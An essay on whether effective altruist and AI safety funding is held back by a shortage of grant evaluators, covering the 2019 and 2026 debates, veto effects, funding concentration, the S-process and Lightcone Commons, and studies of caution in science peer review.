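A grantmaker who is too busy to write half a page about a project may also be too busy to assess it properly. In 2019 effective altruists began to argue about whether a lack of time for vetting was stopping good projects. The movement seemed to have plenty of money and people looking for work at the time.

They called the movement "constrained" by whatever it most needed more of. Each constraint leads to different predictions:

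| What is scarce | What one would expect to see | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funders refuse projects that they have examined and think are good | Another large donor |
| Talent, including founders with good plans | Money sits unspent and evaluators have time to spare | Finding and training founders |
| Vetting | Money sits unspent while applications wait, or funders refuse them without a proper look | Another evaluator |

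Funders may also set the bar too high. They would then review the applications, reject most of them and leave money unspent, which looks the same from outside as a shortage of good founders. To tell the two apart, someone would have to find out how the rejected projects did with funding from elsewhere.

Funders who worry that projects could do harm need more vetting than those who worry only that projects could fail. Suppose half of all projects are worth +10 and the rest are worth nothing. A funder who supported them all without vetting would gain an average of 5 per project, before counting the cost of the grants. If the bad half are worth −15 instead, the average falls to −2.5, and the funder should refuse every project that nobody has time to examine, including the good ones. Warnings about accidental harm therefore create more work for evaluators and make a shortage of them more damaging.

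### Alfrink's argument

Toon Alfrink, the founder of an AI safety education project called RAISE, published *EA is vetting-constrained* in March 2019, partly in response to a post about how hard it was to get a job in effective altruism. He took it as given that effective altruists had billions of dollars and that many talented people could not find work with them. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organizations would gladly use the money to hire these people, and he knew five of their founders personally.

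He offered two explanations for why the money was not reaching the new organizations, and suspected that both were true. Grantmakers might think these organizations were not good enough and would damage the movement's prestige, which it might need to influence governments and universities. Or grantmakers might have too few staff to judge them, so that the safest choice was to wait or fund an established group.

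Alfrink's evidence was mostly anecdotal. One grantmaker interviewed a start-up's founders and then turned them down. When they pressed for feedback, it said it lacked the expertise to evaluate their kind of project and so relied more on references. Another start-up approached at least four grantmakers, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and still hadn't given one when Alfrink wrote. It had once admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application sufficiently.

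The second case fits a shortage of evaluators well, but the first involves a lack of expertise, which another generalist would not have supplied. Both accounts come from the applicants' side, and neither shows that the projects were good.

Alfrink also complained that EA Funds mostly made safe bets. The complaint cited a payout whose manager suggested that established groups could spend the money on child care and better electronics. A commenter pointed out that this payout dated from August 2018 and that the two since then had included less established projects.

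Alfrink first posted anonymously because he was criticizing people who might fund projects he was involved in. He did not expect a bad reaction, but he did not want to take that risk on his colleagues' behalf. He gave his name after readers received the post well. Other founders had the same reason to keep quiet, so more applications may have stalled than anyone complained about in public.

### The grantmakers' replies

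Denise Melchin, who had just handled the first open application round of the EA Meta Fund, reported nearly the opposite of what Alfrink described. The fund supported projects that build up the effective altruism movement. She received far fewer applications than she had expected and could have spent more time on them. About a quarter of the applications were funded. She was reasonably confident that about half fell short, so she did not investigate those further. The rest were borderline, and looking into them generally confirmed her first impression. A year later she reported that the fund still received only about 12 applications per round. She thought her area needed more mentoring and a more active search for founders.

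These figures match the table's description of a talent shortage, at least for movement-building. But they also depend on how many people knew about the fund, whose earlier grantees had all come through its managers' personal network. Meta Charity Funders, a circle of donors supporting similar work, received 101 applications in its first round in 2023 and funded six, for $686,580 in total. Applicants were no longer scarce by then, although good ones may have been. Funding was also limited, because several of the donors had already made their donations for the year.

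Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was roughly right but found "vetting" too narrow a word. Her organization had already funded many of the easier cases, and each further grant took more effort. Sometimes she did not know the people or found the case confusing, and sometimes the founders needed advice, help finding a team, or long conversations about whether they were working toward the right goal. She wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors. She also suspected that lowering the bar for funding would be bad for the world, but said she could not easily explain why and did not really want to. Without her reasons, outsiders could not check whether the bar was in the right place, so Alfrink's first explanation remained unresolved.

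Kulveit thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with good judgment and knowledge of the field. A grantmaker considering an ambitious AI project usually has to consult one of them, and even junior experts hesitate to endorse something complicated. Hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect, since they would all be waiting for the same few advisers.

One commenter doubted that a shortage of vetting held projects back, because venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the industries they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team. But relying on the team's strength would not screen out the competently run but harmful projects that Kulveit feared.

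Another commenter observed that how much vetting a funder needs depends on how high its standards are. He leaned toward lowering them, because he thought worrying about the movement's reputation was making it harder to innovate.

Funders did not always vet established groups closely either. Open Philanthropy had recently acknowledged that it was funding effective altruist community organizations with less oversight and vetting than it wanted to give them, and that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. A shortage of vetting therefore holds back newcomers more than established groups, because a funder short of time can rely on an established group's reputation.

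### Attempts to find more evaluators

The Centre for Effective Altruism had already tried to help new projects find money. In *Announcing Effective Altruism Ventures*, it set out to test whether people would start more organizations if they knew that funding was available. Its staff would evaluate proposals and introduce the best to donors. A critic who later reviewed the project knew of only two grants that came out of it, one for $19,000, and noted that it had launched before securing any funding.

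A successor called EA Grants did secure money first, but the critic found that it gave away millions of dollars less than it had announced. In early 2018 it had little or no dedicated staff, and it paid some recipients so late that they had financial or career difficulties. CEA eventually closed both programs. The first lacked money and the second lacked people to run it, so fixing only one of these problems would not have been enough.

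In *Request for comments*, published two weeks after Alfrink's post, Kulveit proposed a way to save experts' time. Volunteers would screen each project idea for about 15 minutes to remove dangerous information and obviously unsuitable proposals. Two of them would then each spend two to five hours writing a review, one focused on the possible harms and costs and the other on the benefits. The public would comment for a week, a panel would spend 90 minutes rating the idea, and senior people would step in only if the panel disagreed. He planned to try this on ten ideas, with five to eight volunteers giving 15 to 20 hours each.

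Habryka thought Kulveit's process required far too much work. He put the volunteers' time at 75 to 160 hours, not counting the panel's. He had tried for 15 minutes to list one project's drawbacks without its benefits and failed, because the two were too closely connected. He also expected reviewers to misunderstand many proposals and then spend hours criticizing plans the founders didn't have. He preferred a forum thread, where founders could correct such mistakes immediately. He thought a project's value depended mostly on its team, which the first stage of Kulveit's process didn't consider.

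Kulveit replied that he did not trust a random set of forum users to notice the rare, very harmful projects. Habryka's version would probably handle ordinary projects better, since a founder can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes. Kulveit's worry is much stronger for proposals that contain dangerous information, because a public thread would spread the information before anyone could stop it.

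Brendon Wong and Benjamin Pence tried to bring in more donors. Their *EA Angel Group* (2019) invited applications to a group of individual donors who had said the previous October that they had about $600,000 available for early projects. Wong wanted all funders to share applications and evaluations. Linch later described what can happen when funders do not share this information. Several donors quickly funded projects because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would have funded them, but the fund had already rejected some of those projects.

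The group had not yet made a grant through its own application form. Wong blamed months of delay in talks with EA Grants about sharing applications, and time spent on a website where founders could look for volunteers and money. He and Pence had described the website in *Requesting community input on the upcoming EA Projects Platform*. They shelved it after one person tried to block it, partly because that person wanted an organization like CEA to back it. Because hardly any applications reached the Angel Group, its record doesn't show whether extra evaluators would have found good projects.

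A commenter warned the group that good proposals tend to get funded quickly, so a disproportionate share of those still unfunded will be risky. Wong replied that most of the weak applications he saw would have had almost no effect, good or bad.

The EA Hotel took a cheaper approach by housing people while they worked on early projects. Alfrink suggested sending small teams there for three months to test an idea and report the results to grantmakers, who would then have actual work to judge. By March 2019 the hotel was full but struggling to raise money. This complicates Alfrink's picture of a well-funded movement, since small projects could be short of money while large donors had billions.

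Others hoped to train new evaluators or to use forecasts in their place. One commenter on *EA is vetting-constrained* proposed that 100 people each put $10,000 into lotteries, so that ten winners would each have $100,000 to give away and would learn to judge organizations by giving it. In *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects* (2020), ten forecasters predicted how many upvotes 20 possible projects would receive on the forums. The organizer carried out eight of the projects and published five. The forecasters could partly distinguish the more popular ones but were generally too optimistic, and one entered high numbers for projects he wanted to see happen. Five published projects are too few to show much, and popularity is a poor guide to whether a project will do harm.

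When volunteers launched another project-matching website in 2021, Kulveit told them that for work on existential risks, such a platform would depend almost entirely on vetting. They closed the site in 2022, mainly because too few people used it. They also listed vetting among their difficulties.

### The founder's own risk

Some founders never apply for funding. Edo Arad argued in *EA is risk-constrained* (2020) that people who want to do unusual work often have to risk their reputation and financial security. Each person may be right to avoid these risks, but the movement then gets fewer ambitious projects. He suggested insurance or pensions for people who take such risks, and better support for those who fail. He also wanted more vetting, because it brings newcomers into the circle of people others trust.

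One commenter preferred that people save some money first instead of being insured. Another replied that a risky project might have a one in ten chance of success and take six months to test. At that rate a founder would need ten attempts on average, or five years of savings, which few people early in their careers have.

Arad's explanation makes Melchin's small number of applications harder to interpret. A funder who receives 12 applications cannot easily tell whether good founders are rare or have taken safer jobs. More evaluators would do nothing about a scarcity of good founders, but faster decisions and longer grants might attract those in safer jobs.

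Another commenter asked whether anyone should work full-time on a project that no organization will fund, since a lack of funding means that nobody else is convinced. That inference is reasonable if funders have examined the project and turned it down. But if the application is still in a queue, or the funder did not know enough to judge it, the founder has learned almost nothing about the project's quality.

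Even a refusal may contain little information. In a 2021 follow-up, Alfrink described applying to the Meta Fund with an odd project that he gave a 20% chance of success. The fund rejected it without explanation, which he valued at about 0.3 bits of information:

log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32

A fair coin toss provides one full bit of information. He contrasted this with a donor to RAISE who talked to him for about an hour a month and eventually stopped the funding, which gave him what he needed to decide to quit.

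He proposed that grantmakers support more founders in this way, by making a small first grant, talking with them regularly, and ending the funding as soon as the grantmakers lose confidence. This would reduce the risk to both sides, though it would not prevent a sudden harm such as a dangerous publication. It would also take a lot of time. Spending an hour a month on each of 250 projects, about the number of grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2022, would fill roughly one and a half full-time jobs.

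### The dispute in 2026

By 2026 there was much more money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published that May, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. He expected a new grantmaker at his organization to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If it hired one fewer grantmaker, he said, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

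The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this puzzling. He could immediately name five organizations that could each use another $10 million. The fund hires temporary evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if these evaluators do it well.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organization might still lack money. It might want other funders, or its next project might fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. Coefficient Giving might have funded it recently and lack the time to check again, or the organization might be in a queue that nobody could get to soon. A shortage of vetting would produce the last two situations, but more staff would not change whether a project met the bar.

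Another commenter compared the roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety with the 50 full-time grantmakers. Each grantmaker would be responsible for about 28 people, or three organizations of ordinary size. That hardly seems overwhelming, especially since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison left out people who would join the field if they had funding.

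Much of the disagreement is about how grantmakers spend their time. Muehlhauser's teams increasingly decide what the field lacks, recruit a founder and help her start. He said this takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications, and Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up time for it. A commenter argued that the field had a lot of money and few strong applicants, so extra grantmakers would be valuable only if recruiting founders worked. He had not seen convincing evidence that it did. Muehlhauser reported strong success, though he was also advertising the grantmaking jobs.

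People with their own ideas for small projects may gain little from these hires. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size of a little over $40,000, a grantmaker would have to make about 700 grants a year to give out $30 million. The easiest way to give out that much is to make large grants to organizations that can use them.

The hiring round gave the critics evidence. Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but an applicant later posted a rejection email in which Coefficient Giving reported more than 1,500 applications. Few of the applicants may have been suitable, and a grantmaker with poor judgment could do a lot of damage with $30 million. Muehlhauser also said that managers had little time to train people. But if each empty post really leaves that much money idle for a year, it would often be worth hiring the next-best candidate and having someone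 check her decisions closely. Coefficient Giving's high hiring bar is therefore one cause of the shortage it describes.

The departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund also disagreed that evaluators' hours were the main problem. In 2026 he wrote that to give away billions of dollars well, the AI safety community more urgently needed to notice and act on important considerations it was underrating. He doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop such ideas, but he accepted that CEA's grantmaking benefits from dedicated staff, particularly for small grants like those his fund made. His own fund had been short of some kind of capacity. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant reported sending two emails in four months without a reply, and the fund apologized for the delay and for missing the emails.

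Others thought too few funders were willing to take risks. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) called for funders who would act before the expected influx of money, back early projects and put their names to public campaigns. EA Funds also wanted its new AI fund to be fast and tolerant of failure. A funder who accepts more failures can decide with less investigation, which would ease a shortage of vetting without hiring anyone. One participant in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post had the impression that AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

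On balance, the evidence supports Alfrink's diagnosis more for AI safety than for movement-building, where Melchin had time to spare. Even in AI safety, what was scarcest in 2019 seems to have been judgment that funders trusted, which they could not quickly get by hiring more staff. The queue and the closed call for proposals are stronger evidence of a plain staff shortage in 2026. High standards also helped hold projects back in both periods, because they determined how much checking each project needed and what happened to projects nobody had time to check.

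It is harder to say whether good projects were lost. A funder could find out by fully investigating 100 applications that it had rejected after a quick look. If two turned out to be worth funding, it would need better applicants, and if 20 did, it would need more evaluators.

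## Vetoes and the concentration of funding

A founder turned down by one grantmaker can usually ask another. People who complain of a "veto" mean that the founder can't, or that asking would be pointless, but they use the word for several situations. Someone may have the formal power to cancel a grant. A grantmaker may choose to follow an adviser's objection to a project. Several funders may wait for the same colleague's opinion. Or one funder may hold so much of the money that hardly anyone else can replace its grants, although it doesn't control what other donors do.

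CEA had a formal veto over the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2019 the fund's managers chose projects by voting independently and then discussing the results. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) calls their choices recommendations to CEA, which checked that each grant suited its charitable purposes and was practical to make. The managers recommended $923,150 in the April round, and CEA approved all but $48,000, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). CEA did not approve two grants. One would have given copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction, to winners of mathematics olympiads. The other, for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and the fund received a revised version in its next round.

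That kind of veto is fairly mild, since everyone knows who holds it and an applicant can sometimes fix the problem. An anonymous adviser's objection is harder to overcome, because the applicant may never learn what it was.

### The cost of a single objection

The unilateralist's curse has a mirror image. Suppose the ten people in the earlier example judge a good project, worth +1, instead of a harmful one. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If one objection is enough to stop the project, it survives only when all ten get it right, so the chance of losing it is

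1 − 0.841^10 = 82%

This is also the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead when any one of ten people can launch it. The loss falls quickly if more people have to object:

| Objections needed, out of ten people | Good projects (+1) lost | Harmful projects (−1) that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 20% | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 5 | 1% | about 1 in 500 |

In this model, requiring five objections instead of one to block a project saves about four in five good projects and lets through very few harmful ones. Requiring just one would be better only if harmful projects outnumbered good ones by more than 400 to 1.

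Sometimes an adviser objects because she has evidence the others lack, not because she guessed differently from the same evidence. She may know that a founder deceived a previous employer, or that a paper contains a dangerous method. Favorable opinions from nine people who don't know this then mean little. This is a good reason to let one person stop a project when she has specific information that the grantmaker can check, but not when she just has a bad feeling about it.

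Shared errors would make a veto less harmful, just as they weaken the unilateralist's curse. But Bergal found that her policy advisers disagreed surprisingly often, so their errors probably differed a lot.

Because of this disagreement, Hilton feared that experts' separate objections would add up. If each expert could veto a grant for a different reason, almost every policy grant could fail, and a manager with no policy background might take a while to notice. He did not know whether this had ever happened.

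The fund's managers replied that one enthusiastic manager was normally enough for a grant and that they seldom asked more than one or two experts. If each expert had a veto, one expert would block 16% of good projects and two would block 29%. Those losses are serious, but much smaller than the 58% that five experts would block. Habryka conceded that the fund might ask more experts about policy than about other subjects, so some of the effect Hilton feared could be real.

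However, a fund that asked only one expert would also miss 16% of the harmful projects. Asking three and following the majority would cut both error rates to about 7%. This would take more of the experts' already scarce time, but only for grants that were in doubt.

### Three funders waiting for a fourth

Some funders leave the whole decision to another funder. *EA is vetting-constrained* describes a start-up whose founders contacted four funders. Three left the decision to the fourth, which had not yet answered, so the application in effect depended on one funder. The start-up still had no money, although as far as its founders could tell, no funder had concluded that the project was bad.

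Suppose the project was good, worth +1, and any of the four funders could have paid for it alone. If each judged it independently, the chance that all four would wrongly refuse it is about 1 in 1,600. If three follow the fourth, the chance rises to 16%. For a harmful project worth −1, following one funder is safer, because the chance that the project gets funded is 16%, compared with about 50% when the four judge independently.

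Deference therefore protects against the most optimistic funder. It makes sense when the fourth funder knows the field best and the feared harm is serious, but much less sense when that funder has no time to review the application. The other three could have set a date after which they would consider it themselves.

A commenter on Alfrink's post asked Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy whether she thought it was bad that other donors, perhaps with lower standards, sometimes funded projects her organization had deliberately passed on. The answer depends on why Open Philanthropy passed. If its staff found a serious danger, a second funder may be underestimating it. If they thought the project was mediocre or couldn't judge it, the second funder may be correcting their mistake. The second funder can't tell which is the case unless Open Philanthropy explains its reasons.

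### One funder's share of the money

A dominant funder can have much the same effect without anyone deferring to it. The largest entries in an August 2026 tally of AI safety funders were:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
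| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving provided a little over 70% of the money listed for 2025, but about 56% of the money expected for 2026. These shares are rough because many of the figures are best guesses from public information, Coefficient Giving's 2025 total leaves out grants it did not publish, and some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. The 2026 figures are even less certain. For example, the estimate for Longview, which advises large donors, assumes that it will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first.

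A funder can provide a large share of the money while making a smaller share of the decisions. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made 226 grants, averaging about $1.8 million, while Manifund, a platform for small public grants, made 234, averaging about $26,000. Someone who needs $25,000 for a pilot can therefore apply to several funders, but an organization that needs $5 million a year has far fewer options. Concentration thus does the most harm to groups that have outgrown small donors.

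Elmore's PauseAI US shows that a group can survive a refusal from the largest funder. But a group can also lose big funders for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, says many of its former institutional funders stopped or sharply reduced their support because of political or institutional constraints, and it now relies on private donors.

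More funders will not add much variety if their money comes from the same source. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A person he consulted reported an estimate from the AI model Claude of a 10% chance that the leading AI companies' value would fall drastically within two years, and said they would have guessed higher. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of money, some $40 billion a year, depended on two of those companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. Its newly rich employees may disagree about many projects, but they could all have the same reason to refuse to fund a group that campaigns against Anthropic.

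### Regranting

Regranting gives individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion, so a project needs only one person's approval. Manifund works this way. Its regrantors can send money within days, and it publishes their grants.

A single decision-maker is easier to flatter than a committee. In 2022 the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic foundation, kept its regrantors' identities private so that people would not change their behavior around them. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, respected the reasoning but suspected that the secrecy had not really worked. He was commenting on *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026), in which Nathan Young reports hearing that groups of friends performed for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor funded people he or she found attractive. These secondhand stories can't show how common such behavior was, but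 a second evaluator might have caught it. Young wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, and suggested letting people bet on whether an evaluator would fail to declare one.

One person can judge work more reliably once it is finished. Max Harms runs a small fund for research on corrigibility, the quality of an AI system that lets people correct it. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026), he announced prizes that brought his total to $75,000, shared among about two dozen researchers, and said they reflected only his "single perspective". He could read the research instead of predicting how it would turn out, which removes much of the need for a second opinion. However, a prize comes too late to help a researcher who needs money to begin or to stop someone from publishing a dangerous result.

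The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has also begun to fund other grantmakers, though not in AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers at least ten grants of between $200,000 and $10 million, and at least three larger ones, to new or growing funds in global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving hopes that these funds will attract other donors' money. They will add independent judgment only if they can disagree with Coefficient Giving without putting their own funding at risk.

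### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which divides money among its recommenders instead of asking them to agree. Each recommender states how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and that value usually falls as the applicant receives more. The funder then states how much it values letting each recommender direct more money, and software calculates what everyone would fund.

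For example, a recommender with $100,000 might think that the first $50,000 would do the most good at project X and the next $50,000 would do more good at project Y, so she would give $50,000 to each. If a colleague thinks X is worthless, he spends his own share on something else, and X still gets her $50,000.

When a fund averages its managers' scores, one manager can effectively veto a project. Under the scoring system that the Long-Term Future Fund described in 2020, a project that two managers scored +5 and a third scored −5 would average 1.7, well below the bar of 2.5. In the S-process, the third manager's dislike would only reduce how much the project received.

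In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders worked in three groups, or "tracks", and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists what each track recommended. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 30 came entirely from one track. These included $200,000 for AI Safety Camp and $74,000 for Catalyze Impact, both from the Freedom Track. A track that recommended nothing for a project did not necessarily oppose it, since its recommenders may have preferred other uses for the money. Even so, a rule that required all three tracks to agree would have blocked many of these projects.

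The S-process weakens an evaluator's veto but not the funder's. All of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 was Tallinn's money, and he could adjust the final amounts. The fund ran some earlier rounds with several funders, who each decided how much to trust each recommender.

Even without a veto, a project can miss out on funding because nobody has time to understand it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". The fund expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours, or nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent much longer and still felt short of time.

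### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Habryka launched a version of the S-process that any large donor could join. His organization built it partly on software it had developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Lightcone Commons* promises "no mechanism for evaluators or funders to block grants by other funders".

When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose Ann is giving $300,000 and Ben $100,000. Ann wants project X to have up to $100,000, and Ben wants it to have up to $150,000:

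| Part of the grant | Ann pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| **Total: $150,000** | **$75,000** | **$75,000** |

A third donor, Cara, thinks X would do harm. She gives nothing, but X still receives $150,000. She can only try to persuade Ann and Ben not to fund X.

Several other features help unusual projects get funded. Evaluators don't have to read every application, so they can stay within the subjects they know, and a project no longer needs an earlier speculation grant to compete equally. Donors can also give trusted individuals a budget for immediate grants. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into that individual's budget. Lightcone Commons imports applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, much as Wong had wanted funders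 to do in 2019. Someone who uses Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* enters the standard round with the same form.

Donors promised about $24 million for the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million, so together they accounted for roughly 60% of the total. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided.

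Even without a veto, donors may be able to stop a project. They can see where everyone else's money would go and then leave before the round ends. A donor who provides 40% of the round's money could threaten to leave over a single grant, and the others might drop the grant to keep that donor. Habryka personally chooses the evaluators, except those donors bring, and his staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. A commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money toward the staff's preferences.

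Advisers can still damage an applicant's chances. Evaluators can share their comments with everyone on the platform except applicants, and later evaluators will be able to see some of the comments from previous rounds. A mistaken criticism from one round could count against an applicant in the next without her knowing about it.

Habryka has a stake in this design, because his organization lost institutional funders and depends on private donors. Mowshowitz, who is also an evaluator, expects new donors to rely by default on cautious, bureaucratic regranting organizations that all make the same mistakes and miss small and strange opportunities. He has a stake too, since evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct.

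### When the least cautious funder decides

If no funder can stop another, the one who worries least about a project decides whether it goes ahead. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to donors instead of founders. Lightcone Commons named seven evaluators for its first round. If any one of them could get a project funded just by judging it better than nothing, a project worth −1 would have a 70% chance of being funded.

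A harmful project is much less likely to be funded when money is scarce, because an evaluator has to prefer it to something else she could fund. If the weakest project she can afford looks worth +1, she would have to overrate the harmful one by more than 2, and the chance that at least one of the seven evaluators does so is only 15%. As more money arrives, evaluators can fund weaker projects, and the chance rises back toward 70%. A system without vetoes that works well with $20 million could therefore become riskier with $2 billion, unless the number of good projects grows as fast as the money.

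Open discussion also helps, because donors on Lightcone Commons can read most of the evaluations before they commit anything, and Ann and Ben may learn from Cara about a flaw they had missed. Bostrom and colleagues recommended sharing information for the same reason. But the fee gives evaluators little reason to discourage giving altogether, since Cara earns 2% when a donor follows her recommendations and nothing when she persuades him to keep his money.

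Donors can add some protection without giving everyone a veto over everyone else's grants. Lightcone Commons lets each donor decide whether a trusted individual's immediate grants need the donor's review, a checklist or no check. A donor could leave small research grants unchecked but insist on reviewing grants for election campaigns and for work with dangerous biological information. The delay from review would then fall on grants where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

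Such a check protects only the donor who asks for it. If Cara has evidence that a founder is dishonest, another donor may still fund him. Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear such allegations and publish its verdicts and reasoning, so that funders, conferences and training programs would not each have to rely on rumor. The accused would at least know the charge and could answer it. Young also wanted some body to which people could report problems. He did not know how such a body could avoid discouraging people, but he thought it would be bad not to have one.

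## Errors of commission and errors of omission

A body like the ones Chen and Young proposed would hear about founders who had behaved badly, but nobody would bring it a complaint about an organization that never started. Funders have the same difficulty when they look back on their own decisions, which can go wrong in two ways:

| | The project would do good | The project would do harm |
|---|---|---|
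| **Funder supports it** | Success | Error of commission |
| **Funder refuses it** | Error of omission | Harm avoided |

The table simplifies. Funding a useless project is also an error of commission, though usually a less harmful one. Refusing a good project is an error only if the funder had money to spare or spent it on something worse, and the loss is small if another funder pays for the project.

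### Which errors a funder sees

Harmful grants are identifiable and often criticized. People still criticize the OpenAI grant nine years later, and small grants draw criticism too. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, searched EA Funds' public database and singled out a $100,000 grant for a video game. Nobody could write the same post about the applications EA Funds refused, because it does not publish them.

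*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports that scientists abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders reject, along with the research behind them. Once a project has been abandoned, observers cannot tell whether it would have done good or harm.

This can mislead a funder trying to learn from experience. Suppose she approves 15 applications. Nine do 10 units of good each, five achieve nothing and one does 20 units of harm, for a total of 70. After being criticized, she approves only ten the next year and leaves the rest of her money unspent. Six do 10 units of good each and four achieve nothing, for a total of 60. Her success rate is 60% in both years and the second year has no scandal, so her record looks better although she did less good. But if the harmful grant had done more than 30 units of harm, she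 would have been right to become stricter.

### Three reasons for caution

A grantmaker may be cautious because she never finds out what benefits were lost when she refused a grant. She may think a grant is worth making but avoid it because she or her employer would take the blame if it went wrong. Or she may have weighed the harms and benefits and concluded that the harms are larger, in which case strict screening can be correct.

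The applicant gets the same refusal whatever the grantmaker's reason, but her dealings with other funders can help reveal it. She has reason to warn them if she expects harm, but if she fears blame, she may quietly recommend the project to a donor with less to lose. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, would hardly have referred good policy applicants to private donors if it had thought those applicants were dangerous. The remedies also differ, since evidence about refused projects would help a grantmaker who lacks information but would do little for one who already believes in the project and is worried about her employer.

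The departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund was cautious for something close to the second reason. He narrowed what he would consider because of the risks to CEA. Most of the fund's grants were well within what CEA could do, but the exceptions took up a disproportionate amount of time. These included grants to individuals and to for-profit companies.

Legal risk is a more serious concern than embarrassment, because a charity that breaks the rules can endanger everything else it does. But when a manager stops considering a whole class of grants, even a complete list of refusals would not show the resulting omissions. The departing head said that such grants remain within the successor fund's scope, and that EA Funds and CEA are working on ways to make them easier.

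### Evidence from science funding

Researchers have studied this kind of caution much more closely in science. They usually use "risky" to mean likely to fail, whereas effective altruists worry about projects that do harm. Their studies therefore show how evaluators treat unusual proposals, but not whether evaluators overrate the danger of harm.

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers for review, and reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities. The most novel fifth of the proposals scored lower, although a little novelty raised scores. This result comes from a smaller group of 689 reviews, and nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so very novel proposals may really be worse on average.

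The random assignment gives firmer support to the finding that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field. The nearest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Specialists may notice real flaws that others miss, so their lower scores are not necessarily wrong. But a fund that consults specialists about policy proposals and generalists about the rest could unintentionally set a higher bar for policy.

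Discussion among reviewers can also make them more critical. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other experts and could then change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to theirs, those who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

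Part of that gap may come from the reviewers' initial scores, since someone who has already given a very low score cannot be shown a much lower one. Reviewers with middling scores, who could have been shown either higher or lower ones, changed theirs by nearly equal amounts, 0.63 down and 0.56 up. The gap widened again when Lane and colleagues compared each reviewer's responses across proposals. Criticism probably does have more influence than praise, but how much more is uncertain from these experiments.

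The largest study, Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), examined 103,164 rounds of funding by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2015. It measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. Depending on the measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. Novel grants, however, were more likely to be renewed.

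Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny of risky work may be justified, but they suspect that NIH goes too far. One reason is that, among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, which may mean that risky projects had to meet a higher standard to be renewed. However, all four measures of risk use the results of the first grant, which reviewers could also see, so some of the penalty could be for poor results rather than for taking risks.

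Evidence from other funders is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes studies that found that the European Research Council penalized high-risk research and that a Swiss program gave novel scientists lower ratings. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), which had data on failed applications, found no statistical link between a proposal's novelty and its acceptance by the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The paper treats this as evidence that funders prefer conventional ideas, but it only means that novel proposals did no better or worse than others.

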